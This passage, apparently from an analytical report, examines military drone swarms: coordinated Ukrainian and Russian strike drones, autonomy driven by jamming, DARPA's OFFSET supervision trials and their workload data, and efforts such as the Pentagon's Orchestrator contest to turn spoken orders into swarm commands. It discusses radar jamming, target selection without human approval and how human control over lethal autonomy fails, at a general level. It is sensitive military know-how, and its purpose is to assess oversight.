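Ukraine has come closer to achieving the coastal commander's aim, though more slowly. Welsch has recorded more than 1,500 successful Ukrainian strikes on Russia and the occupied territories since 2023, and calls attacks on Russian air defence positions the most important constant among them. He says these attacks, repeated over years, opened corridors through which long-range drones could reach refineries and factories. RUSI adds that small drones launched from uncrewed boats have destroyed expensive air defence equipment near the coast.

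This method suppresses air defences by destroying them with explosives, one position at a time. A destroyed radar can't resume working when the jamming stops, as a jammed one can. But the method takes months, must be repeated constantly as Russia replaces its losses, and would not help someone who has to get four aircraft past the defences tonight.

*В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, uses defence ministry statements to count more than 122,000 Ukrainian drones shot down between January and the end of November 2026. The record for one night was 1,441. Owl Insight considers the ministry's data almost certainly heavily manipulated, and Ukraine doesn't publish how many drones it launches, so outsiders can't calculate an interception rate.

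Around 10% of strike drones sent against Russian air defences reach their targets, according to a RUSI study cited in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Thomas Withington gives the same figure as a rule of thumb in Business Standard's *Russia says it shot down record 1,336 Ukrainian drones in overnight attacks* (2026), but he is an associate fellow at RUSI, so the two estimates are not clearly independent. He also says that years of fighting have taught Ukraine a great deal about how Russia's air defences work. Israel had the same advantage in the Bekaa, but a swarm sent against an unfamiliar defence on the first night of a war would not.

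### Small groups that share out the work

None of the raids so far needed drones that coordinate with each other. The simplest form of coordination is older than the drones. The Straits Times cites Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, in service for more than 20 years, which crews can fire in salvoes so that the first missile attacks the most important target, the second attacks the next most important, and so on.

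The Straits Times credits Israel with the first use of a drone swarm in combat, in Gaza in 2021, where the drones tracked down Hamas groups that were firing rockets. It is unclear how the drones communicated or how much they decided without a pilot, so the case is part of the history of drone swarms but is weak evidence.

Far more is public about the software of Swarmer, a company that supplies Ukrainian units. A typical group has one reconnaissance drone and two bombers, each carrying up to 25 small bombs. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a newsletter article that summarises reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, describes a crew of three: a planner, a navigator and an operator. The operator sets the search zone, watches the reconnaissance drone's video, in which targets are marked, and orders the strikes. The software chooses which bomber attacks and when, based on each bomber's distance from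 the target, battery charge and remaining bombs. The bombers keep attacking until they detect that the target is destroyed.

The group divides its work in the same way as the drones in the coastal mission, which bid for jobs. It is small, and rather fragile because it has only one scout and its drones can't take evasive action under fire.

Pasika, made by the Ukrainian firm Sine Engineering, automates an earlier part of the flight. The drones navigate on their own to an area that someone has defined, then circle there, exchanging messages by radio, until an operator identifies the targets and orders the strike. A National Guard operator told *The Economist* that Pasika had been very effective against massed Russian assaults, which arrive too fast for drones flown one by one. His account is first-hand but includes no figures.

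Russia's V2U attack drones coordinate by sight. Each drone in a group has wings of a different colour, and the colour gives its place in a queue. A red drone might take the most important target and an orange one the next most important. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over the red drone's target. This is a simple version of the coordination by observation that Scharre suggested a decade earlier. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may act out of turn, and the drones behind follow its mistake.

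| Case | What the drones did themselves | Who chose the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza, 2021 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Swarmer | Divided the attacks between two bombers and repeated them if needed | The operator, from the scout's video |
| Pasika | Flew to an area and waited there together | The operator |
| V2U | Kept a queue and took over after a miss | People appear to set the order of priority; who or what picks each object is unclear |
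| Spider Web, 2025 | Part of the flying, with help from machine vision | Ukrainian planners |

The raid in the last row relied heavily on human direction, though people often cite it as the first great swarm attack. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service hid 117 small drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and struck four airfields at once. Ukrainian sources claim hits on around 40 bombers. RUSI fairly calls the drones partially autonomous and the attack "swarm-like", but people picked the airfields, smuggled the drones into range and timed the strike. The attack came as a surprise because the drones were hidden in trucks.

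Sources disagree about how common real coordination between drones has become. *Drone Swarms Go to War* calls coordinated groups a "battlefield staple" in Ukraine, while RUSI says nobody has used swarms there on any meaningful scale. RUSI's description fits the numbers better. One Ukrainian officer said his unit had used Swarmer's software more than 100 times. With three drones each time, that is a little over 300 flights, about as many as Russia's long-range launches in a day and a half in November 2026.

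Swarmer says that it has tested 25 drones together, that it was preparing a test with 100, and that it designed its software for up to 690. Some Ukrainian analysts expect mature swarms of a few dozen drones to take another two or three years, mainly because the radio network becomes harder to manage as the group grows. But in March 2026 Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front. *The Economist* suggested that swarms may have played a role, though hundreds of individually piloted drones would have looked much the same from the ground.

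### How jamming pushes both sides towards autonomy

A remotely flown drone needs two radio links, one to carry the pilot's commands to the drone and one to send video back. The command signal is weakest relative to the jamming in the last seconds before the strike, because of the drone's distances from the pilot and the jammer. RUSI notes that high-definition video can fail suddenly after a few kilometres, even without jamming.

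Engineers reduce this dependence in steps. The first is to let the drone keep tracking a target the pilot has already chosen, so that it can finish the attack if it loses the link near the end. The American company Auterion has sent Ukraine tens of thousands of kits that can do this and also navigate on their own. A further step is to send fewer messages. Swarmer's operator can transmit to the group only once a minute, which gives a defender much less to detect and jam. A later step is for drones to navigate without satellites and find targets themselves, which the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law names among its next challenges.

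Each step reduces the operator's control. If Swarmer's operator sees a civilian walk into the area just after a transmission, the order to stop may have to wait nearly a minute. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 1.7 km in that time. If a drone can find its own targets after the link fails, the defender's jamming blocks the order to stop without stopping the attack.

Armies have also turned to autonomy to save labour. According to *The Economist*, even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, and both armies are short of people. But jamming explains the form that autonomy has taken in Ukraine, where designers first automated the parts of the flight that enemy jammers disrupted.

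### Attacks reported without a link

Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes two reports from 2026 about drones that are furthest along in this development.

In June, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that Ukrainian forces had used ten "Terminator" drones that relied on onboard AI to identify and attack targets after losing their communications link. The drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers. The account rests on the word of one person, who develops drones himself. The article reporting it gives no independent confirmation of the deaths or of what the software did. It also omits whether the ten drones coordinated with each other, which autonomous drones must do to count as a swarm.

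In July, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. It had an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had been fully autonomous. This report also comes from one side of the war, but it is the better of the two because it is based on a drone that other people could examine.

The missing antenna supports a narrower conclusion than the commanders drew. If they are right about the hardware, nobody was steering the drone when it struck and nobody could have called it off. But its software might have used the cameras and fast chip to search for a target and select it, or only to compare the ground with a stored map and reach a point that a Russian planner had chosen before launch. Investigators couldn't tell which from the wreckage as described. They would need the drone's software or its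 flight records.

Mission-level control differs greatly between the two cases. A planner who picks a point on a map has made a decision that others can trace and judge, even if it was criminal. If the drone was programmed only to look for vehicles or people, its makers and its commander left the most important part of the decision, the choice of target, to image recognition. Nobody could have stopped the drone in flight in either case.

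### Chinese forces

The evidence on Chinese swarms consists mainly of claims and expectations. RUSI points out that the common vision of clouds of Chinese drones invading Taiwan is sometimes based on light shows, which are entirely pre-programmed. Such shows demonstrate that a country can launch many drones cheaply, but not that the drones could find and jam a radar. The American war games don't provide that evidence either, because their Chinese drones were based on the organisers' estimates.

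No Chinese system in these accounts qualifies as a fielded jamming swarm, and no Chinese swarm has a combat record against an air defence. China may well have capabilities it has not shown, and its capacity to manufacture drones is a good reason to take that possibility seriously. But judging what its forces can do today would require trials or exercises that outsiders have observed.

### No confirmed jamming swarm in combat

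The public record contains no combat case, confirmed by more than one party, in which drones divided the work among themselves to jam or deceive an air defence's radars. Israel used jamming and decoys against an air defence in 1982, but a general in Tel Aviv coordinated the operation. Swarmer's drones divide the work among themselves, but they do it to bomb soldiers and equipment. The V2U coordinates without radio, but it too is used for strikes. Russia's decoys crowd a defence, but they don't reorganise themselves when it changes.

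In 2016 Filbert described the combination of electronic attack with a coordinated swarm as still emerging in tests, and later projects have remained at that stage. Asia Times reports on AMASS, a Pentagon project to develop thousands of autonomous drones that could overpower air defences from sea, air and land, but the article gives no sign that anyone has used them in a war.

A few secret uses are possible. A country that had jammed a modern air defence with a swarm would have good reason to say nothing, and Israel still keeps details of the Bekaa attack classified after more than forty years. But regular use in Ukraine would probably have come to light by now, because a war on that scale leaves wreckage to examine. Within weeks, people had identified the chip and cameras in the Zaporizhzhia drone and found that it had no antenna. A downed drone carrying a jammer would attract at least as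 much interest.

There is even less combat evidence on what happens to a commander's authority. In the best-documented cases, Swarmer and Pasika, a person chooses the target while the drones are in the air, and Swarmer's operator can still abort the mission. The coastal commander, by contrast, gives her order before launch and may lose contact for the ten minutes in which the jamming matters most. There are a few wartime reports of drones operating out of contact, but no reliable account of whether they did what their commander intended.

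## How many drones one person can supervise

In Ukraine, a crew of three typically runs a Swarmer group of three drones. In DARPA's OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme, one person managed to direct about a hundred ground and air robots through a mock town. The exercises produced unusually detailed measurements of how hard the commanders had to work, but much weaker evidence on whether a commander could have noticed a mistake and stopped it in time.

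### How one order can direct many drones

Researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many robots one person can run. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, describe it with a simple formula:

Fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to give it new instructions. If a drone can work alone for five minutes and each instruction takes 30 seconds, one person can run eleven drones. Earlier research that Taranta and colleagues cite put the practical limit at eight to twelve.

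If one order goes to ten drones at once, the same 30 seconds amount to three seconds per drone, and fan-out rises to 101. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of earlier experiments, found that commands to a whole group could keep an operator's workload constant as the group grew, while manual control produced the highest workload.

However, the formula assumes that the drones need attention at different times. If all thirty of the coastal commander's drones needed individual instructions at once, she would take 15 minutes to deal with them.

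In OFFSET, the group orders were called "plays". In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, the computer scientist Julie Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback, who picks a rehearsed play and adjusts it to the weather and the other team. One play sends several drones to examine the outside of a building. The commander picks the building, and the software finds nearby drones with the right cameras. The commander can also choose each drone individually, which gives more control but takes longer.

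Before a mission, the team combined plays into a plan with several stages. The commander then started each stage with a signal, which took little more than pressing a button. But commanders had no real way to change the plan's structure during the mission, so they responded to new information by composing extra plays. According to Adams, a commander's workload rose while preparing a play and dropped after sending it. A menu of plays also limits commanders to orders that the designers foresaw, a restriction that language-model interfaces are meant to remove.

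*Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (Prabhakar, Abraham and colleagues, 2020) describes another method, tried with four ground robots at an earlier OFFSET exercise. The operator shaded part of a map on a tablet, and each robot planned its own movements so that the group spent more time in the areas that mattered most. In simulation, the robots covered the shaded areas while converging on a target they had found and avoiding a hazard. Orders can be given quickly this way, but the operator's input is only one of several influences on each robot's movements, so it is harder to predict where each robot will go.

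### The exercises in mock towns

DARPA held five outdoor exercises at US military training sites between October 2018 and November 2021. Two industry teams built competing systems. Raytheon BBN led one team, which included Adams's group at Oregon State University, and Northrop Grumman ran the other.

The final exercise took place at Fort Campbell, on a site about 300 metres across with about 45 buildings. In the scenario, an enemy was developing a weaponised contagion in the town, and the robots had to find and secure the most important targets. Printed markers represented hostile fighters, bombs, medics and clues. Some markers had short-range radio transmitters, so that a "bomb" could disable a robot or a robot could disable the bomb.

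The Raytheon team's commander worked from an upstairs room in a virtual reality headset and could not see the robots directly. The headset showed a model of the town with icons for each robot's task, battery and radio contact. The robots reported over a mobile phone network to a central program, which passed on orders and chose robots for the plays. This arrangement would not count as a swarm under the stricter definitions, because so much depends on one program.

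Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* In the measured sessions with one commander, the team used at most about 93 real vehicles, and simulated ones took the total past a hundred. In one of these sessions, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles over two hours, some of them simulated. In the team's largest session, with 140 real vehicles in the launch area, two commanders divided the town between them.

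Taranta and colleagues report a larger number for Northrop Grumman's system, with one operator controlling 174 real vehicles. At the start of one mission, nine plays and 14 marks sketched on a map were enough to send out every available vehicle. But the team did not measure workload, and it took part mostly in the scouting phase because its vehicles could not locate themselves precisely enough to enter buildings.

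### What the workload figures mean

Adams and colleagues measured workload in two ways. About every ten minutes, an experimenter asked the commander to rate mental effort, listening, speaking, visual demand, physical effort, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7. Sensors also collected data: a chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured noise. Software used these readings to estimate the mental, listening, speaking and physical parts of the workload, and took the visual part from a model. Every five seconds it combined the parts into a total out of 100, and it counted 60 or more as overload.

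The commanders crossed that threshold in eight of the twelve measured sessions. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams says they did so "frequently, but just for a few minutes at a time". This is consistent with the figure of about 3%, which comes from the same study. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in overload. (The paper gives 3.2%, which appears to be the overload count divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.) Overload took up about 31 minutes in 17 hours, spread over many short periods, the longest of which lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

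| Period in November 2021 | Share of estimates in overload |
|---|---|
| All twelve sessions | 3.1% |
| 11 November, 15:00 session, with 26 simulated vehicles | 9.5% |
| 16 November, first 35 minutes, with official visitors watching | 16.2% |
| 16 November, after the visitors left | 4.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00 session, with high winds and network failures | 6.1% |
| 18 November, final session, for the one commander measured | 0% |

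The average understates how often commanders were overloaded at difficult moments. Overload was most common when a commander had to get many vehicles moving quickly, and the longest period of overload came during network trouble. The coastal mission lasts forty minutes and could consist almost entirely of such moments. At the rate recorded with visitors watching, its commander would be overloaded for more than six minutes.

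The number of vehicles also explains less about workload than the headline suggests. Because of rain, the team held four of the twelve sessions in a hotel with simulated vehicles. One of these had only 26 vehicles but the highest average workload estimate of any session. Its commander's own workload ratings were the lowest on average, so at least one of the two measures was misleading.

The true share of overload could be higher or lower than the software's estimate of 3%. The software may have missed some overload because the headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers filled in visual demand with a fixed average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. That average can't rise during a crisis, and one commander considered visual demand the largest part of the job. The software may also have overestimated overload, because stress raises heart rate and breathing,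 and it sometimes classified this as heavy physical work by a commander who was barely moving.

The sample also included only two commanders, both of whom had helped to develop the system since 2017 and used the interface for several hours a week. Soldiers who had taken a short course might do much worse than these experts.

Adams and colleagues say the commanders completed their missions, but they do not give a score for each mission to compare with the workload, which can be manageable even when a mission is going badly. On 17 November, network failures kept nearly all the real vehicles on the ground for the first 90 minutes.

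### The people behind the single commander

In the Raytheon team, the "swarm commander" issued orders to the robots. In Northrop Grumman's, the commander decided what the robots should do and a separate operator issued the orders. Taranta and colleagues describe the whole team:

| Role | People | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm commander | 1 | Set the objectives and changed the plan as the mission developed |
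| Swarm operator | 1 | Turned the plan into orders and reported what the robots found |
| Health engineer | 1 | Watched the network and dealt with faulty robots |
| Field operations officer | 1 | Organised launch, recovery, repairs and safety |
| Field support | 8–9 | Placed and recovered the robots and helped to keep people safe |
| Supplier's network engineer | 1 | Helped with the radio network |

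The team therefore had 13 or 14 people for 174 vehicles, or roughly 13 vehicles per person. Even the smallest drone in Ukraine can need six people, so this is still a large improvement. Some of the work existed only because this was an exercise with cheap robots, and Taranta and colleagues expect less field support to be needed as the technology matures.

The ratio of one person to 174 vehicles is misleading mainly because the operator's job was narrow. The team divided the work according to how much each person could handle. The operator could direct that many vehicles partly because someone else decided what they should do and an engineer dealt with faults. Adding more drones might leave the operator's workload unchanged but give the engineer more faults than one person can handle.

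The Raytheon commanders had help too. A colleague told them which plays to issue, and others ran the central program, changed batteries and watched for danger around the town. But both commanders said that talking with colleagues increased their workload. One found it particularly hard when a colleague switched rapidly between asking for information and asking for new orders.

The coastal commander's thirty drones are well within the numbers these teams managed. But if she works alone, she has to set the objectives, issue the orders and notice faults herself. If she has a team, the person who sees that a rescue helicopter needs a frequency may have to tell someone else before the jamming can stop.

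### When the number of drones changes

A swarm in battle can shrink suddenly. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied how such changes affect someone watching the swarm. They showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the participants had to report its colour and rate their workload.

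Sixteen participants watched clips of 4 to 20 drones, with the number changing by no more than two from one clip to the next. Workload for a given number of drones tended to be higher if the previous group had been larger and lower if it had been smaller, but accuracy changed little. Watching ten drones after twelve, for instance, could feel harder than watching ten after ten.

The other 18 participants saw groups of 8 to 24 drones, with changes of up to 16. When the number changed by eight or more, the effect on workload disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases. Hunt and colleagues think a big change makes people start afresh mentally. That may be right, but they had predicted that bigger changes would affect workload more, and the ratings showed the opposite. The samples were small, and the paper describes patterns in the averages without reporting significance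 tests.

If defenders shoot down a few drones in a jamming swarm, say four of thirty, the commander's job may not feel easier, even though she has fewer to watch. However, the study's participants only watched. They gave no orders and had no reason to stop anything. Real software could also report a missing drone automatically.

### Trust and stopping in time

Some incidents at Fort Campbell are informative about whether commanders trusted the software the right amount, could predict its behaviour and could stop it quickly, although neither OFFSET team set out to test these things.

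In one session that mixed real and simulated drones, the software would assign either kind to a play. A colleague told the commander to launch only simulated ones, so the commander had to select each drone by hand, knowing that a mistake could launch a real one near the safety staff. The commander described feeling "red lined" when doing this. In terms of the fan-out formula, the commander had gone back from giving one order for many drones to giving an order for each, because they had lost trust in the software.

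Too much trust is harder to detect. If the commander had wrongly believed the software would choose only simulated drones, the workload would have stayed low until a real one took off. Low workload is therefore poor evidence that a commander is exercising the human judgement that military rules require. To measure trust properly, researchers would have to make the software fail in some runs and record whether the commander noticed.

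Even the people who had built the system found it difficult to predict what it would do. One commander said that placing a waypoint required some knowledge of how the route planner worked, because the planner could discard points or send a robot the long way around the town. When two commanders shared the swarm, one had trouble telling whose orders had caused an event near the boundary between their areas. A soldier without the builders' technical knowledge would probably find both problems harder.

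The clearest example of late intervention came on 17 November, in gusts of 45 km/h. At 13:31 the commander started the mission plan, and drones of an older model began falling almost immediately. The headset wasn't receiving current positions, and the commander couldn't issue orders until the connection returned. Colleagues were already asking for the drones to come back. The commander began trying to recall them at 13:37, about six minutes after starting the plan.

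No opponent was jamming the network, the fault was obvious to people at the site, and everyone wanted the drones back. If the coastal commander's rescue helicopter took off at 02:32 and she faced the same six-minute delay, she would send her order at 02:38, two minutes before her time limit would have stopped the jamming anyway.

Outdated information can be as dangerous as missing information. At another point in the exercise, the robots' reported positions were at least half a minute old, but the team kept sending orders. "We were flying blind," the commander said. An order based on a drone's displayed position could send it through airspace that another drone had since entered.

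A commander's workload can be low even when contact with the vehicles is lost. In the final session, the commanders lost communication with the vehicles at about 14:35. At 14:40, the commander being measured gave the session's lowest self-rating of workload, and the software's estimate was also the lowest of the ten taken alongside self-ratings. There was nothing to do except wait for the network. The day before, a commander who kept trying to issue orders through a failing system had recorded the longest overload of the exercise. In both cases, the workload figure showed how busy the commander was but not whether they were in control.

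### From a mock town to electronic attack

The printed markers made it easy to identify what the robots had found, because software could read a marker, look up its meaning and place an icon on the commander's map. Adams and colleagues warn that a system that must recognise real objects or electronic signals may make more mistakes, and that showing the commander how certain each identification is could increase workload. The Northrop Grumman robots' "electronic warfare" payloads were Bluetooth transmitters standing in for real equipment, so they did not test this problem.

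Jamming is also hard to supervise because its effect is visible mainly on the defender's screen, and better recognition can't solve that. A drone can detect that a radar is still transmitting, but it can't easily tell whether the crew sees a clear picture or noise. If the radar goes silent, the crew may have given up or may be waiting for the transports. The commander could therefore have accurate information about all thirty drones and still not know whether the mission was working.

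The amount of information also limits how many drones one person can supervise. In one Northrop Grumman run with 100 robots, the swarm identified 600 markers in about 20 minutes, or one every two seconds. Nobody could check each marker and also run the mission. Adams and colleagues call 14 orders in about a minute a very high number, and that rate allows more than four seconds for each order. A jamming swarm would face radars that can change frequency from one pulse to the next. The commander can't approve each response to such a change, but can decide in advance which radars and frequencies the drones may jam.

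The Raytheon interface also assumed a fast, reliable connection to the battlefield. Northrop Grumman's system depended on a central program for its plays, and Taranta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could command the swarm if that program failed or lost contact with the robots. At an exercise at Fort Benning, the company Heron Systems demonstrated an alternative in which robots divided tasks by auction and could receive them through other robots when out of direct contact with the operator. A stop order could reach a jamming swarm the same way, unless the defenders had cut off the whole group.

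A commander who still has a link can prepare for a late intervention by setting up stop orders as plays. She can quickly order all transmissions to stop without knowing what each drone is doing, but that would expose the transports. An order to clear one frequency would help the helicopter with less risk to the transports. If every drone receives that order and checks its own transmissions, she doesn't have to identify the drone causing the problem, but she still has to notice the problem and know the frequency.

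## How an order becomes machine action

The US military now wants software that turns an order in ordinary language into instructions for a mixed group of vehicles, so that commanders are not limited to a menu of prepared plays. A commander would then depend on the software to interpret her order as she meant it, sometimes minutes before she could no longer correct it.

### What the order has to contain

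An order for mission-level control needs seven parts. The coastal commander's order already had six of them, and the table adds a priority.

| Part | The commander's order | What the software still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Keep the radars in the area from guiding missiles at the transports | Which drone jams or deceives which radar |
| Area | Stay in a box with a floor, a ceiling and a border | Each drone's path |
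| Time | 02:00 to 02:40 | When each drone transmits |
| Priorities | The radar closest to the transports comes first | How many drones each radar gets |
| Forbidden actions | No explosives, and nothing on the airport's frequencies | Which of the other frequencies to jam |
| When to ask a person | Report signals missing from the library and leave them alone | Whether a signal matches the library |
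| Loss of link | Turn back after fifteen minutes without contact | What counts as contact |

The details in the last column can affect what the drones jam. If the software mistakes a harmless transmitter for a radar in its library, the drones will jam that transmitter without violating the order.

Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, gave a shorter list in the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). He wanted orders that express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". Constraints can include the operating area and forbidden actions. His list doesn't explicitly mention when the machines must ask a person or what they should do if nobody can answer, and both determine whether a person can intervene after the mission starts.

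### Where two reasonable readings differ

Even with all seven parts, a careful officer and a careful programmer could read this order differently. It covers "the radars in the area", but a radar 5 km outside the area could also guide a missile at a transport inside it. Depending on the reading, the drones would either ignore that radar or jam it.

Search radars raise a similar problem. They don't guide missiles, but they show the tracking radars where to look. If the area contained three of each and the software assigned drones to all six radars instead of only the tracking radars, each radar would face half as many drones, and the burn-through ranges would be about 19% longer.

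The priority has to become a number, because "comes first" could mean that all thirty drones jam the closest radar, or that it gets twelve drones while two others get nine each. The time limit is unclear too. If the drones have to stop transmitting by 02:40, the transports have cover until then. If they have to be out of the box by 02:40, a drone flying at 100 km/h from 10 km inside the border must head for the border by 02:34.

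The stop condition of fewer than twelve drones could cause the most trouble. Suppose the defenders shoot down four drones, leaving 26, and jamming then splits these into groups of 16 and 10 that can't communicate with each other. The smaller group may count only its own drones and return to base, and the swarm would lose ten working jammers, more than a third of those it had left.

A human subordinate would probably ask about some of these points before leaving. Software could do the same by looking for interpretations of the order that lead to different plans and showing them to the commander. It would have to be selective, because answering forty questions before every launch would be no better than using a menu.

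### Turning speech into tasks

Some software already handles simple spoken orders. Military Times' *Voice-controlled drones a military game-changer, Primordial Labs says* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a former Marine told a small quadcopter to climb 125 feet and then move 50 metres north of a soccer goal. Primordial Labs' software, Anura, breaks an instruction into steps, passes them to the drone's flight software and monitors their progress. According to the company's chief executive, Anura doesn't use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and everything runs locally.

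The start-up Scout AI gives AI models a larger role. TechSpot describes a closed military test in California in which someone entered a command phrase and an AI model planned the mission. That model had more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and it delegated parts of the plan to models about a tenth its size on a ground vehicle and several drones. The smaller models issued their own commands to the driving and flight software, and an explosive drone destroyed the target.

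Each handover can lose part of the order. If three levels each preserved its meaning 98% of the time, and their errors were independent, about 94% of orders would arrive with their meaning intact. A separate program can check the finished plan before launch, but some errors are much easier to catch than others.

| Error | Example | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | The plan needs 60 minutes of jamming from drones with energy for 40 | A calculation of each drone's energy |
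| Broken limit | A drone's path leaves the box | A comparison with the map |
| Lost limit | The software leaves out the ban on the airport's frequencies | A list of bans that someone enters separately |
| Misheard number | "Fifteen minutes" without contact becomes "fifty" | Reading the order back, or a warning that the timer is longer than the mission |
| Wrong purpose | The drones concentrate on search radars while the tracking radars keep working | A person who reviews the plan and knows what it is for |

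A checking program is good at the first two because it can compare numbers. It misses a limit dropped in translation if it takes its rules from that same translation, since the plan and the check then contain the same mistake. A translator should therefore never produce the only copy of the limits. Reading the order back helps with the rest, provided the commander sees the times, frequencies and borders, because a paraphrase could sound right to her even when the plan is bad.

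Demonstrations like those of Primordial Labs and Scout AI show that orders can be translated into machine actions, but they don't measure how often the translation fails. To be 95% confident that fewer than one order in a hundred goes wrong, testers would need about 300 correct translations in a row. People outside the company should write the test orders, including some ambiguous ones, because developers soon learn which phrases their own system handles well.

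### The Orchestrator contest

The largest public attempt to build such a translator began on 13 January 2026. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, joined Donovan's group and the US Navy in offering up to $100 million in prizes for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". The software had to turn voice, text or touch into instructions for vehicles from different makers. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* describes the contest as a shift from buying drones in bulk to making them usable. Replicator, an earlier programme to buy thousands of drones, had missed its delivery goal.

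Companies had twelve days to apply. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* reports that those selected had to be ready for the first round within ten days of being notified. The rounds, or "sprints", would get harder over six months, and a company that failed one would be eliminated. Successful companies could receive further contracts.

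One sample order in the guidance, to place five craft "in echelon left" (a slanting line), is almost a programming command. Another was for the vehicles to hold position, save battery and wait for more orders "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". It doesn't define a threat or specify what the vehicles should do when one crosses the line. A translator has to get those details from earlier orders, ask for them or guess.

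According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, the contest had five phases, and the later ones included acquiring and engaging targets. SpaceX and xAI reportedly worked together on the entire project. Several defence officials worried about generative AI in weapons and wanted to limit it to translating commands, without letting it control the drones.

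OpenAI took part on roughly those terms, through two defence companies the Pentagon had selected. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI's technology would only turn commanders' speech into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets.

That limit is clear for an order like "echelon left", but much less clear for "keep the radars from guiding missiles at the transports". Someone or something has to turn that phrase into a list of radars, and whoever or whatever makes the list helps choose the targets. If the translator passes the phrase on unchanged, the next piece of software has to make the choice. A company can keep its model out of targeting only if the people giving orders are specific, or if another part of the system chooses the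 targets and a person approves its list.

Google left the contest on 11 February, after the Pentagon accepted its proposal. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove that the review caused the withdrawal.

The contest was originally due to end in the summer of 2026. Meanwhile, the Pentagon moved the two bodies behind it under a new office for unmanned systems, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). On 19 November the department announced that the programme had advanced, in a statement relayed by Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Evaluators had tested each entry live and considered whether it reduced operators'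 workload, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. The department plans to publish the results when the contest ends, so ten months after the launch outsiders have no error rates from it. Workload alone would be a poor way to choose a winner, because software that misunderstands an order and doesn't ask about it can also reduce workload.

### Control by boundary

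Announcements can be vague about who chooses a target. Five days before the contest opened, the Pentagon ran an experiment called Swarm Forge, in which a leader drone and three explosive drones struck three simulated tanks. The narrator of the official video said the leader "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets. Both could be true if the operator chose the tanks first and the leader then found them again in flight, which is a very different task from choosing them.

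The Swedish strike-drone trial of January 2026 had a clearer division of work. People drew the map, as Amir reported, and set the type of target. The software searched within those limits, ranked what it found and attacked an armoured engineering vehicle. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* adds that the drone needed only a button press to start. It spent about 200 seconds on reconnaissance and finished the mission in under 320. A pilot stood by to take over.

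This is control by boundary, in which people decide where an attack may happen and what kind of object the drone may attack, and the software picks the individual object. The method depends on how much people know about the area. If they have checked that it contains only military vehicles, most of the software's possible mistakes are tolerable, but if a farmer drives a tractor into it, the farmer's safety depends on whether the software can tell a tractor from an engineering vehicle. The short mission helped, because little can change in five minutes.

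*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the software company Scaleout, describes a test at Karlskoga that Tom's Hardware treats as a separate event. The software looked for missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles, and scored each object on criteria that people can set for the mission. If a target disappeared from view, the drone flew to the target's last known position and searched again. If a higher-scoring target appeared, the software could switch to it without human approval.

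Scaleout says the drone located targets to within 1 or 2 metres but doesn't say how often it misidentified them. The misidentification rate matters more for human control, because a drone with precise targeting can still hit the wrong vehicle. The company acknowledges that fog made detection harder.

A boundary works less well for jamming. An explosive does most of its damage close to where it lands, so limiting where a drone may strike also limits the harm. A jamming signal carries past the boundary. It is still a quarter as strong at 20 km from the drone as at 10 km, and a receiver well outside the area may be sensitive enough to be disrupted. The coastal commander therefore needs limits on frequency, power and direction as well as a boundary, because a drone can do something she has forbidden without leaving the area.

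### When the link fails

The two directions of a radio link can fail separately. In the earlier calculation, a jammer 10 km from a drone needed a hundredth of the commander's power to match her signal from 100 km away. The same jammer would need about 1.2 times her power to match the drone's reports at her receiver, assuming that the jammer is 110 km from her, on the far side of the drone, and that the drone's radio is as powerful as hers. A weak jammer could therefore block her orders while the drone's reports still reached her.

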